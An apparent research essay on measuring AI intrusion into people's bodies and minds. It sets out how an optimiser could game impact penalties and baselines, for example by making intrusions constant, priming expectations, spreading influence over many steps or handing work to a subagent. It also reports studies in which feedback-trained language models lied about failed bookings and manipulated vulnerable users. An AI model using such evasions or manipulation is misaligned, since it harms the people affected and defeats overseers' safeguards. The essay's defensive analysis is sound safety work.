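*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) argued that many practical systems can never eliminate covert channels. In one example, a payroll program with a low security clearance asks a secret program to calculate someone's pay, waits for confirmation, and then resets the hours worked to zero. The secret program could leak information by varying how long it takes to confirm. Engineers can prevent this by blocking the confirmation and sending an empty reply at once. But this makes the system unreliable, because the payroll program no longer knows whether its request arrived and may reset the hours before the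 secret program has calculated the pay.

Moskowitz and Kang also showed that a limit on the rate can fail completely. Engineers usually measured a channel by its capacity, which here means the highest average rate it can sustain in the long run. Imagine a channel without errors in which the first bit takes 1 tick of the clock to send, the second takes 2 ticks, the third 4, the fourth 8, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

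n / (2ⁿ − 1)

This approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero, even though a sender can transmit 4 bits in 15 ticks without error. A channel that transmits 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

They therefore proposed the "small message criterion". Besides checking the capacity, designers should decide what short message they would tolerate, based on its length, how accurately it arrives and how much time it takes. The equivalent for a boundary would be a limit on how many bits may enter the viscera within any hour, or any year. This would catch the burst of 100 bits, which a long-run average would hide.

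A limit on the number of bits still wouldn't be enough to answer miyazono's question. A machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to kill a patient sends a single 1-bit message. A limit that ruled this out would have to be below 1 bit, so it would also rule out tossing a coin to decide whether to give the patient a drop of ethanol. A useful limit has to take into account how the bits affect the person.

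### When the decision rule stops working

Critch's framework suggests one way to draw the line. A boundary could count as violated once the description error, meaning how badly a decision rule predicts what the system does, becomes too large.

Measuring the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence changes nothing, because the smallest error any rule can achieve equals the infiltration. But Critch also mentions the Wasserstein distance, for cases where there is a natural distance between states. It is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

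This can distinguish the two machines that add ethanol to a drip. Suppose the coin decides whether the patient's blood alcohol stays at zero or rises to a level d. Someone who guesses the level without seeing the coin will have an average error of at least d/2. If d is 0.001%, that error is 0.0005 percentage points. If d is 0.4%, which can kill, it is 0.2 percentage points, or 400 times as large, even though the divergence is 1 bit in both cases.

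The Wasserstein distance is an improvement for quantities such as alcohol, temperature or pressure. It works less well for a whole person, because someone has to decide how a small change in the brain compares with a large bruise. Distance also isn't always a guide to harm, since moving a needle a millimetre can turn a vaccination into a severed nerve.

Critch requires that the rule also keep working later, which suggests a natural threshold wherever the damage is sudden. A person who drinks a glass of wine still weighs options in much the same way the next morning, but after a lethal dose of alcohol there is no decision rule left to describe. Between these two doses, the rule might keep describing the person well as the dose rises and then fail over a narrow range. A limit could be set just below that range.

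Some losses have no such break. Sedation deepens gradually, and dementia can take years, so the error may rise smoothly from negligible to total. The error also depends on which rule we test. Critch allows a family of rules, and someone who has been brainwashed may follow one of them very consistently. If we fit a new rule after the brainwashing, the error may therefore be close to zero. Using the old rule would detect the brainwashing, but it would also count ordinary learning as damage, as the starting-state baseline did.

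The aggregation function also remains a problem. Critch says the function that aggregates the errors should match the one for infiltration closely enough that a limit on one implies a limit on the other, for example by using an average or a maximum for both. But an average error over a lifetime can be small even if the rule fails completely for an afternoon.

### Information that matters for survival

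Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert also tie information to function in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018). They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. Even accurate information doesn't count as semantic if losing it would not affect the system's survival.

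In an invented example of the calculation, an animal's food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the rocks nearby are equally likely to be red or grey. The animal remembers both facts correctly, so its memory and its surroundings share 2 bits of mutual information. It starves if it goes to the wrong side.

1. Choose a measure of survival and a later time at which to apply it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use low entropy, because living things keep themselves within a narrow range of states, but they allow other measures. Here it is the chance that the animal is alive tomorrow.
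2. Calculate that chance for the world as it is. The animal always finds its food, so the chance is 100%.
3. Break the link between the animal and its surroundings without changing how often each memory or each environment occurs. The animal still remembers "left" half the time, but its memory no longer matches where the food is. Calculate its chance of survival again. The difference between the two results is the value of the information.
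4. Break only part of the link at a time, and find the smallest amount of information that keeps survival at its original level. That amount is the semantic information.

| Memory that no longer matches the world | Mutual information left (bits) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| Colour of the rocks | 1 | 100% |
| Place of the food | 1 | 50% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

The animal has 1 bit of semantic information, because losing track of the rocks doesn't lower its chance of survival. The value of the 2 bits together is the 50 percentage points they add to that chance.

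The same procedure could separate harmful leaks from harmless ones. We would break the link between the environment and the viscera and see whether the person's chance of survival changed. The leak would count as harmful if that chance rose, and harmless if it stayed the same. The faint traces that a neighbour's radio leaves in someone's body would therefore count as harmless, however many bits they contained.

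This test detects harm that depends on matching the attack to the patient's condition, but it misses the simplest attacks. Suppose a machine tosses a coin and poisons the patient on heads. Breaking the link means the poisoning no longer matches the coin, but it still happens half the time, so the patient's chance of survival doesn't change. The test would detect a machine that injects insulin only on evenings when the patient's blood sugar is already low. If blood sugar is low on half of all evenings, breaking the link makes the injections happen on random evenings, and the dangerous combination occurs on a quarter of evenings instead of half.

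A worse problem with the low-entropy measure is that it counts a nightly sedative as improving the patient's viability, because the sedative makes the patient's sleep more predictable. Measuring viability by the chance of being alive avoids this problem but misses unrequested sedation, mind control or a stolen diary as long as the victim survives.

Detecting plain poisoning requires comparing the patient's chance of survival with the machine to an inaction baseline, the chance of survival without it. The result is a change in the risk of death rather than a number of bits. Someone still has to choose a limit, but people have experience setting limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 from an activity is normally intolerable for members of the public, while a risk below 1 in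 a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk should reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

### A limit or a price

Once there is a score, designers can build it into an AI as a hard constraint or as a penalty:

Constraint: maximise reward, subject to leakage ≤ ε

Penalty: maximise reward − β · leakage

Here ε is the limit and β is the penalty for each bit. These rules can lead to very different plans. Suppose an AI has three ways to improve a patient's sleep.

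| Plan | Reward | Leakage (bits per step) | Within a limit of 0.1? | Reward after penalty (β = 10) | Reward after penalty (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient what helps | 10 | 0.02 | yes | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Adjust the patient's drip slightly without asking | 11 | 0.09 | yes | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Fit an implant without asking | 40 | 2 | no | 20 | 0 |

The constraint rules out the implant, but the AI then adjusts the drip, because under the constraint a leak of 0.09 bits is no worse than one of 0.02. Any system that maximises reward under a limit has the same reason to use its whole allowance. Under the penalty, with β at 10, the AI fits the implant. Raising β to 20 makes asking the patient the best plan, but the AI would still fit the implant if it were worth 100 instead of 40. With both the constraint and the penalty, and β at 20, the AI asks the patient however valuable the implant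 is.

Nozick drew nearly the same distinction for rights. He treated them as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to reach a goal, and contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights" that tries to minimise the total number of violations. The second view could require someone to violate one person's rights to prevent two other violations. In the comments under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, one reader gives the example of killing Hitler in 1940. The person replying considers adding a rule to minimise net boundary violations, but worries that this comes very close to utilitarianism.

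davidad has described both uses. His night watchman has a utility function, so it weighs outcomes against each other. But in December 2022 he also wrote of boundaries as a safety property against which to model-check policies, meaning that a program would verify a plan against a formal rule before anyone carried it out. A plan that failed the check wouldn't run, whatever its benefits.

A constraint suits intrusions that are severe, avoidable and hard to reverse, such as surgery without consent or anything that destroys the boundary altogether. The limit has to apply only to what the AI adds, since otherwise a virus could make every plan, including doing nothing, break the constraint. It also has to allow for chance, because every plan has some probability of injuring somebody, so someone must choose an acceptable probability as well as an acceptable leak.

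A penalty suits leaks that nobody can avoid, such as breath, heat and noise, where the AI should take reasonable care but keep working. It shouldn't be the only protection against severe intrusions, as the implant example shows. To deal with the daily saline injections, the penalty must also rise with repetition, or there must be a separate limit on the total.

The Orange Book's audit figure suggests that a threshold can call for monitoring without forbidding a flow or charging for it. The figure is 1 bit in 10 seconds, a tenth of the rate the guideline accepts in most settings. Exceeding it means only that administrators should be able to see who is using the channel. A hospital could likewise let its AI make small adjustments to a patient's drip within an agreed range, but require it to report them to a nurse long before they reach the limit.

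## How can an optimiser exploit the baseline or the threshold?

Suppose designers train an AI to maximise

reward − β · max(0, L − B)

where L is the measured leakage into the protected system, B is the leakage in the baseline case and β is the price of each bit. The AI can improve its score by leaking less. It can also raise B, or find intrusions that barely register in L. A fixed limit, L − B ≤ ε, leaves the same options open. The AI doesn't have to intend any of this. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores best, and changing the comparison may be cheaper than respecting the boundary.

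### Exploits that follow from the definitions

No published experiment appears to have trained an AI against an infiltration score, so the exploits in this part are inferences from the formulas.

The simplest exploit is to make an intrusion constant, which brings its score to zero. For example, an AI that tosses a fair coin each night to decide whether to sedate a patient can escape the penalty by sedating the patient every night, twice as often as before.

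When the baseline is what the patient expects, the AI can change the expectation. Before starting nightly injections, it could tell the patient that this ward sedates everyone. If that raises the patient's estimate from 1% to 90%, the first injection adds 0.15 bits of misprediction instead of 6.64. The announcement adds no infiltration because the patient hears it. Like the televised police warning in Blackmun's footnote, it changes expectations without anyone's agreement.

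Comparing total leakage with the inaction baseline lets the AI trade one flow for another. Suppose smoke and fumes from other people's homes leak 0.30 bits per step into someone, and that separate leaks add up. An AI in charge of the ventilation filters out 0.20 bits and releases a calming drug that adds 0.20 bits. The total is still 0.30, so the difference from the baseline is zero, although two thirds of the new total comes from the AI. With a measure that also counts influence through the senses, an AI could do the same by hiding friends' messages to a person and sending its own.

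This trade combines interference with offsetting. Filtering the smoke may be good, since most people would like less of it, but the AI can use the credit for filtering to offset the drug. Designers could count only what the AI adds, which would give 0.20. But the AI would then have no reason to filter the smoke and would face no penalty for hiding the friends' messages.

An AI can also spread its influence over many steps so that each one stays under the limit. Limiting the sum as well as the maximum doesn't always prevent this. In the example of a process that copies a fair outside bit into the viscera, the score per step at low copying rates grows with the square of the rate. Copying the same number of bits more slowly therefore lowers the total score, as long as no mark shows which bits came from outside.

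| Chance of copying at each step | Steps | Inner bits copied, on average | Score at each step (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.0003 | 0.29 |

A regulator who allowed 3 bits in total would stop the fast version and pass both slow ones. There is some evidence that repetition has a more than additive effect on people. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that repeated exposure to manipulative language model outputs was associated with lower rates of recovery, and that changes in behaviour persisted at a one-week follow-up. A limit that resets every day would not account for this.

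An optimiser can also change what counts as inside. If an AI sends signals to an implant in someone's brain, the signals stop counting as infiltration if the designers class the implant as a sense organ. Critch's rule assigns each part of a boundary to whichever side controls it more, so an AI could bring about such a change by itself. The more control it gained over someone's hand, the stronger the case would be for counting the hand as passive boundary. Zarncke's program for discovering agents has a related weakness. It merged agents that interacted a lot, and if it merged a person with their AI, there would be no boundary between them to violate.

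### Giving up options to change the comparison

In work on the theory of impact measures, Stuart Armstrong gives a worked example of an agent that accepts a loss to change its own counterfactual. The example is a calculation, not an experiment with a trained agent.

A robot in a gridworld earns a reward of r for reaching a blue button eight steps away. Its penalty is a simple version of Turner's attainable utility measure, based on one other goal, which is worth p for reaching a red button. If the robot is n steps from the red button and the discount factor is γ, that goal is worth pγⁿ. The robot has no interest in the red button, but it pays a penalty whenever a move changes this value. It has three plans to choose from:

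1. Walk straight to the blue button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it and ends up seven steps away again. The penalty is 2p(γ³ − γ⁷).
2. Take a detour of 46 steps, which leads up to 30 steps away from the red button. The penalty is 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).
3. Block itself from moving south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30, and then walk straight to the blue button. The red button lies to the south, so the quickest way to reach it is now to wait above it until the block ends and then take three steps south. This takes equally long from anywhere on the straight path, so walking no longer changes the value. The robot pays only once, when it blocks itself, and the penalty is p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³).

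With γ = 0.9, r = 2, p = 1 and a block of 31 turns, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk straight there | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Take the detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block southward moves, then walk straight there | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The robot was never going to go south, so the block doesn't make its behaviour safer. The robot gives up that option only because it affects the penalty. The advantage of blocking depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and the same block, the robot would lose 0.22 by blocking and only 0.08 by walking straight, so it would need a shorter block to gain anything.

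Armstrong set out the example for the stepwise inaction baseline, but it also works for the inaction and starting-state baselines. In both, the comparison robot stays where it began, seven steps from the red button. The penalty at distance n is then p|γ⁷ − γⁿ|, and the real robot can lower it by making sure it can't reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

One commenter pointed out that a penalty of this kind normally gives an agent consistent preferences over time. The inconsistency arises because the example treats the block as outside the environment. If the environment's description recorded whether the block was on, the robot would have a reward that depends on the block. The commenter conceded that designers wouldn't want that either. Another commenter thought that giving up options is sometimes good, since an agent might trade general power for a narrow ability that is enough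 for its task.

In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the problem to the penalty's dependence on what the agent could do, rather than to resetting the baseline at every step. If a penalty depends only on the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. This is reassuring for infiltration, which depends on what happens under φ and not on the AI's unused options.

### Leaving the work to a subagent

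Armstrong also argues, in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that an agent can defeat every impact measure that uses the stepwise inaction baseline by building a second agent, a subagent, to do what the penalty discourages. Once the subagent is running, the original agent does nothing for ever. The stepwise baseline compares each of the original agent's actions with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. The penalty is exactly zero if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise some penalty remains, but it partly measures how random the environment is.

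The agent still has to build the subagent without incurring a penalty. In the gridworld, the robot assembles a second robot without legs, programs it to wait for two turns and then act freely, and finally attaches the legs. None of these steps changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so the attainable utility penalty stays at zero.

With the inaction baseline, whether a subagent helps an agent avoid the penalty depends on the deviation measure. It doesn't help if the measure is based on the state of the world, because the subagent and everything it does are missing from the baseline world and so count as deviations. Armstrong calls such measures non-indexical. Attainable utility is indexical, meaning that it depends on what this particular agent could achieve. According to *Subagents and impact measures*, a subagent lets an agent become stronger than an indexical penalty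 would allow, but not weaker.

A commenter replied that inaction rollouts, which predict what follows if the agent does nothing more, should catch the subagent. The commenter suggested including a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed, so that building it would always incur a penalty. Armstrong answered that this requires identifying what a subagent is, which he considers unsolved and perhaps unsolvable. The commenter disagreed, because the designer only has to recognise the earlier state. Armstrong's other answer, which seems stronger to me, is that the penalty for building the subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job safely, because the subagent can work without any penalty once it is built.

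An AI could get around a boundary by writing a program that sedates a patient every night, starting it and then doing nothing. A stepwise baseline without rollouts would find no violation by the AI on any later night. Comparing the patient's inner states with those in a world where the AI had never acted would reveal the sedation, because that world wouldn't contain the program.

### What language models learn from users' feedback

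An AI penalised for infiltration could replace an implant with a conversation, because Critch's formula exempts the senses and so counts no infiltration from text. In a comment on a post by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, one reader suggested that manipulation can still be defined more or less objectively, as infiltration across human Markov blankets. Critch's formula would miss everything in the experiments below, which use text. These experiments on language models offer the closest evidence that optimisation can produce influence nobody asked for.

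Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers retrained the model after each round of conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users' harmful desires, such as a wish to return to drugs, if doing so earned a good rating.

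The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable by describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify those users and encourage their harmful desires, while behaving properly with the rest. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Averaging a boundary measure over users would also hide the problem. If an AI passes 1 bit into each of the 2% and nothing into anyone else, the average is 0.02 bits per user, well under a limit of 0.1.

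Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking model from lying about successful bookings, but the booking model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Filtering out one kind of influence therefore moved the model towards a subtler kind, much as a limit on the score per step would reward an AI for spreading its influence over many steps.

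Williams and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models before training. In one setting, they also measured the effect on users, and the trained model greatly increased the share who went on to do something harmful they had only been considering. All the users were simulated, because repeatedly deploying such models to real people and collecting their feedback would be expensive and might be unethical.

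Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a program to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. They added its predictions to the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

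| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

Users attach hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation on a warm note. Versions trained to attract hearts became more cheerful, and too much of this training led the chatbot to keep closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores also fell as the weight on hearts rose.

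Because of the random assignment, we can be fairly confident that the training caused the extra hearts. But a heart only records a tap on a screen, so the test doesn't show whether users changed their opinions, moods or habits. It also can't show how the chatbot affects people compared with having no chatbot, because its baseline is another version of the chatbot.

Later studies fill part of this gap. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences and warns that such models could come to shape people's preferences. It says that researchers still need to test this with feedback from real people, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. In *PRISM-X* (2026), real people compared replies from models tuned to their own preferences with those from an untuned model, and ranked the replies by how much they liked them. These rankings don't measure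 whether a model has changed people's preferences.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, and compared the models' effect with that of a static flip card. The card is the most useful baseline of the group for judging boundaries, because it can inform people without adapting to them. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what a model learned from feedback, which would require comparing the model with its version before that training. None of these studies combines real users, training on their feedback and a measure of how those users changed relative to a baseline.

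### Rewarding the AI as if it had no influence

The defences considered so far penalise influence, but one can also remove the reward for it. In an example from a comment under *counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, a program picks a sequence of five posts to maximise clicks. A user clicks on each cat post with probability 50%, and otherwise leaves the site. The user clicks on the first panda post with probability 40%, but after reading it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

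| Sequence | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions couldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A program that maximises real clicks shows pandas. If designers instead reward it for the clicks it would get with people's opinions unchanged, it shows cats. It may still change those opinions, but doing so would not increase its reward.

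In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend this idea to an agent that acts many times. They divide the world into a delicate part, Z, which the agent shouldn't use as a means to its ends, and a robust part, S, which it may. They draw a causal graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over Z if it could do better by controlling Z. This can happen only if the graph contains a path from the agent's action through Z to its reward.

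To remove the incentive, designers cut every arrow that leads from the agent's action to Z, including those that run through S. They make the cut only in the model they use to calculate the reward. Instead of the usual expected reward, the agent maximises

E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where a is the action under consideration, ā is a default action and Z_ā is the value that Z would have taken under the default. The agent gets credit for its effects on everything except Z. In the usual objective, Z_ā would be Z_a, the value Z takes as a result of the agent's own action.

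The paper gives three ways to set the default:

- **A policy baseline** simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy.
- **A state baseline** uses a rule for how Z normally changes.
- **A fixed state** keeps Z as it is now, which works if it would hardly have changed.

In each case, the default value of Z must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Otherwise the agent would again have a reason to influence Z.

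In the paper's first test, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the calculation instead assumes that the person stays on the path, the short path is worth nothing, so the robot takes the long one. If it pushes the person in by accident, it notices that the way is clear and takes the short path. The researchers say this flexibility is often what people want. But the robot also benefits from the accident, and the objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the river.

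The second test simulated recommenders for ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw and came back more often when the recommendations were good. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured recommenders that made users' tastes easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty to the site as robust. All three defaults slowed the change in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

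Preferences still changed. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because users always became more interested in what they saw. An older method, which moved the recommenders to new groups of users at every step, slowed the change at first but eventually produced more of it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part of the world behaves acceptably when nobody is trying to steer it. They call this stability and think it is hard to prove.

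In a related objection, Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose when the protected variable shares information with something the reward counts. Suppose a program that picks opponents in a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger one who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The player loses, overrates the sword and buys it. Designers could try to protect players' ranking of the swords by rewarding the program for what players would buy if that ranking hadn't changed. But if the match also teaches players where the shop sells the sword, some would buy it even with their ranking unchanged. The program would still choose the same match, and players would still come to overrate the sword.

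Under the original one-step method, an agent may still influence the protected variable as a side effect. The method's inventors agreed, and added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clear. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes a broader concept, an impact incentive, which includes influence that is only a predictable side effect. Designers could protect the player's knowledge of the game as well as their ranking of the swords. But a commenter noted that each additional protected variable makes the program less able to do its job, and that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same thing more easily.

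This approach depends on having the right causal graph. Suppose designers protect a shopper's opinions but forget tiredness. If tired people buy more, the AI can gain by sending messages late at night, because the graph has no arrow for that effect and so nobody has cut it. Even with a correct graph, experiments usually can't supply the numbers the calculation needs. For example, how often someone visits a site affects both their clicks and their later preferences. The calculation needs the real number of visits for the clicks and the default number for the preferences, but no user can visit at both rates at once. A simulator can calculate both, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the user.

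To apply this to boundaries, one would treat a person's viscera, meaning their inner state, as delicate. An AI that made an intrusion constant, or led the person to expect it, would then get no credit for how that changed their inner state. The same rule would stop a medical AI from getting credit for curing anyone. If the calculation sets the patient's health to whatever it would have been under the default, the AI gets no more credit for giving the right medicine than for giving none. Someone would have to decide which parts of a patient the AI may try to change, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a moral decision.

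### What each defence costs

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the baseline before deployment | Training people to expect intrusions, redrawing the inside | Trading flows, spreading influence | The baseline goes out of date |
| Have someone else set it | The AI or its operator picking a convenient default | Flaws in the measure itself | The outsider needs access and expertise, and the AI may persuade them |
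| Score capacity instead of actual flow | Lowering the score by being predictable | Giving up unused options | It flags almost every physical path |
| Use a path-specific objective | Changing protected variables to earn reward | Influence as a side effect | It needs a correct causal model |

Fixing the baseline works only if designers fix everything that goes into the score, including φ, the default action, the division into V, A, P and E, and the aggregation function. But designers will want to update these as people change, and each update gives the AI another opportunity to exploit the baseline. For example, if a regulator allows the flow each year to exceed the previous year's level by 0.02 bits per step, it can rise by 0.2 bits per step in ten years without ever breaking the limit.

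An outside evaluator would help with the robot that blocks its own moves. A commenter on Armstrong's argument suggested that the evaluator could calculate the penalty as if the robot had not restricted itself. But if the evaluator accepts promises, the robot can promise always to follow the plan with the lowest penalty. High-penalty actions then drop out of the calculation, which removes most of the penalty. An AI can also talk to the person or institution doing the evaluating, so whoever sets the baseline needs protection from the same kinds of influence.

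Scoring capacity brings back the problem that Armstrong found, because a channel's capacity depends on what the AI could do. Suppose an AI has a scalpel it never uses, which gives it a 1-bit channel into a patient. It permanently locks the scalpel away and persuades the patient to accept an implant that provides another 1-bit channel. If capacities add up, the total hasn't changed, but the AI has exchanged a channel it would never have used for one it will use. This is only partly cheating, because the patient is safer from the scalpel. A regulator could refuse to let the loss of one channel offset the gain of another, but the AI would then have less reason to give up the scalpel.

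Path-specific objectives are the only defence in the table that deals directly with persuasion, since designers can protect a person's opinions however the AI influences them. But the designers need to know what those opinions would have been without the AI. The commenter who described the panda posts pointed out that a site can't easily work this out from one user's clicks. The site could learn from people who have each seen only a single post, but it would have to discard most of its data, and its recommendations might become much worse.
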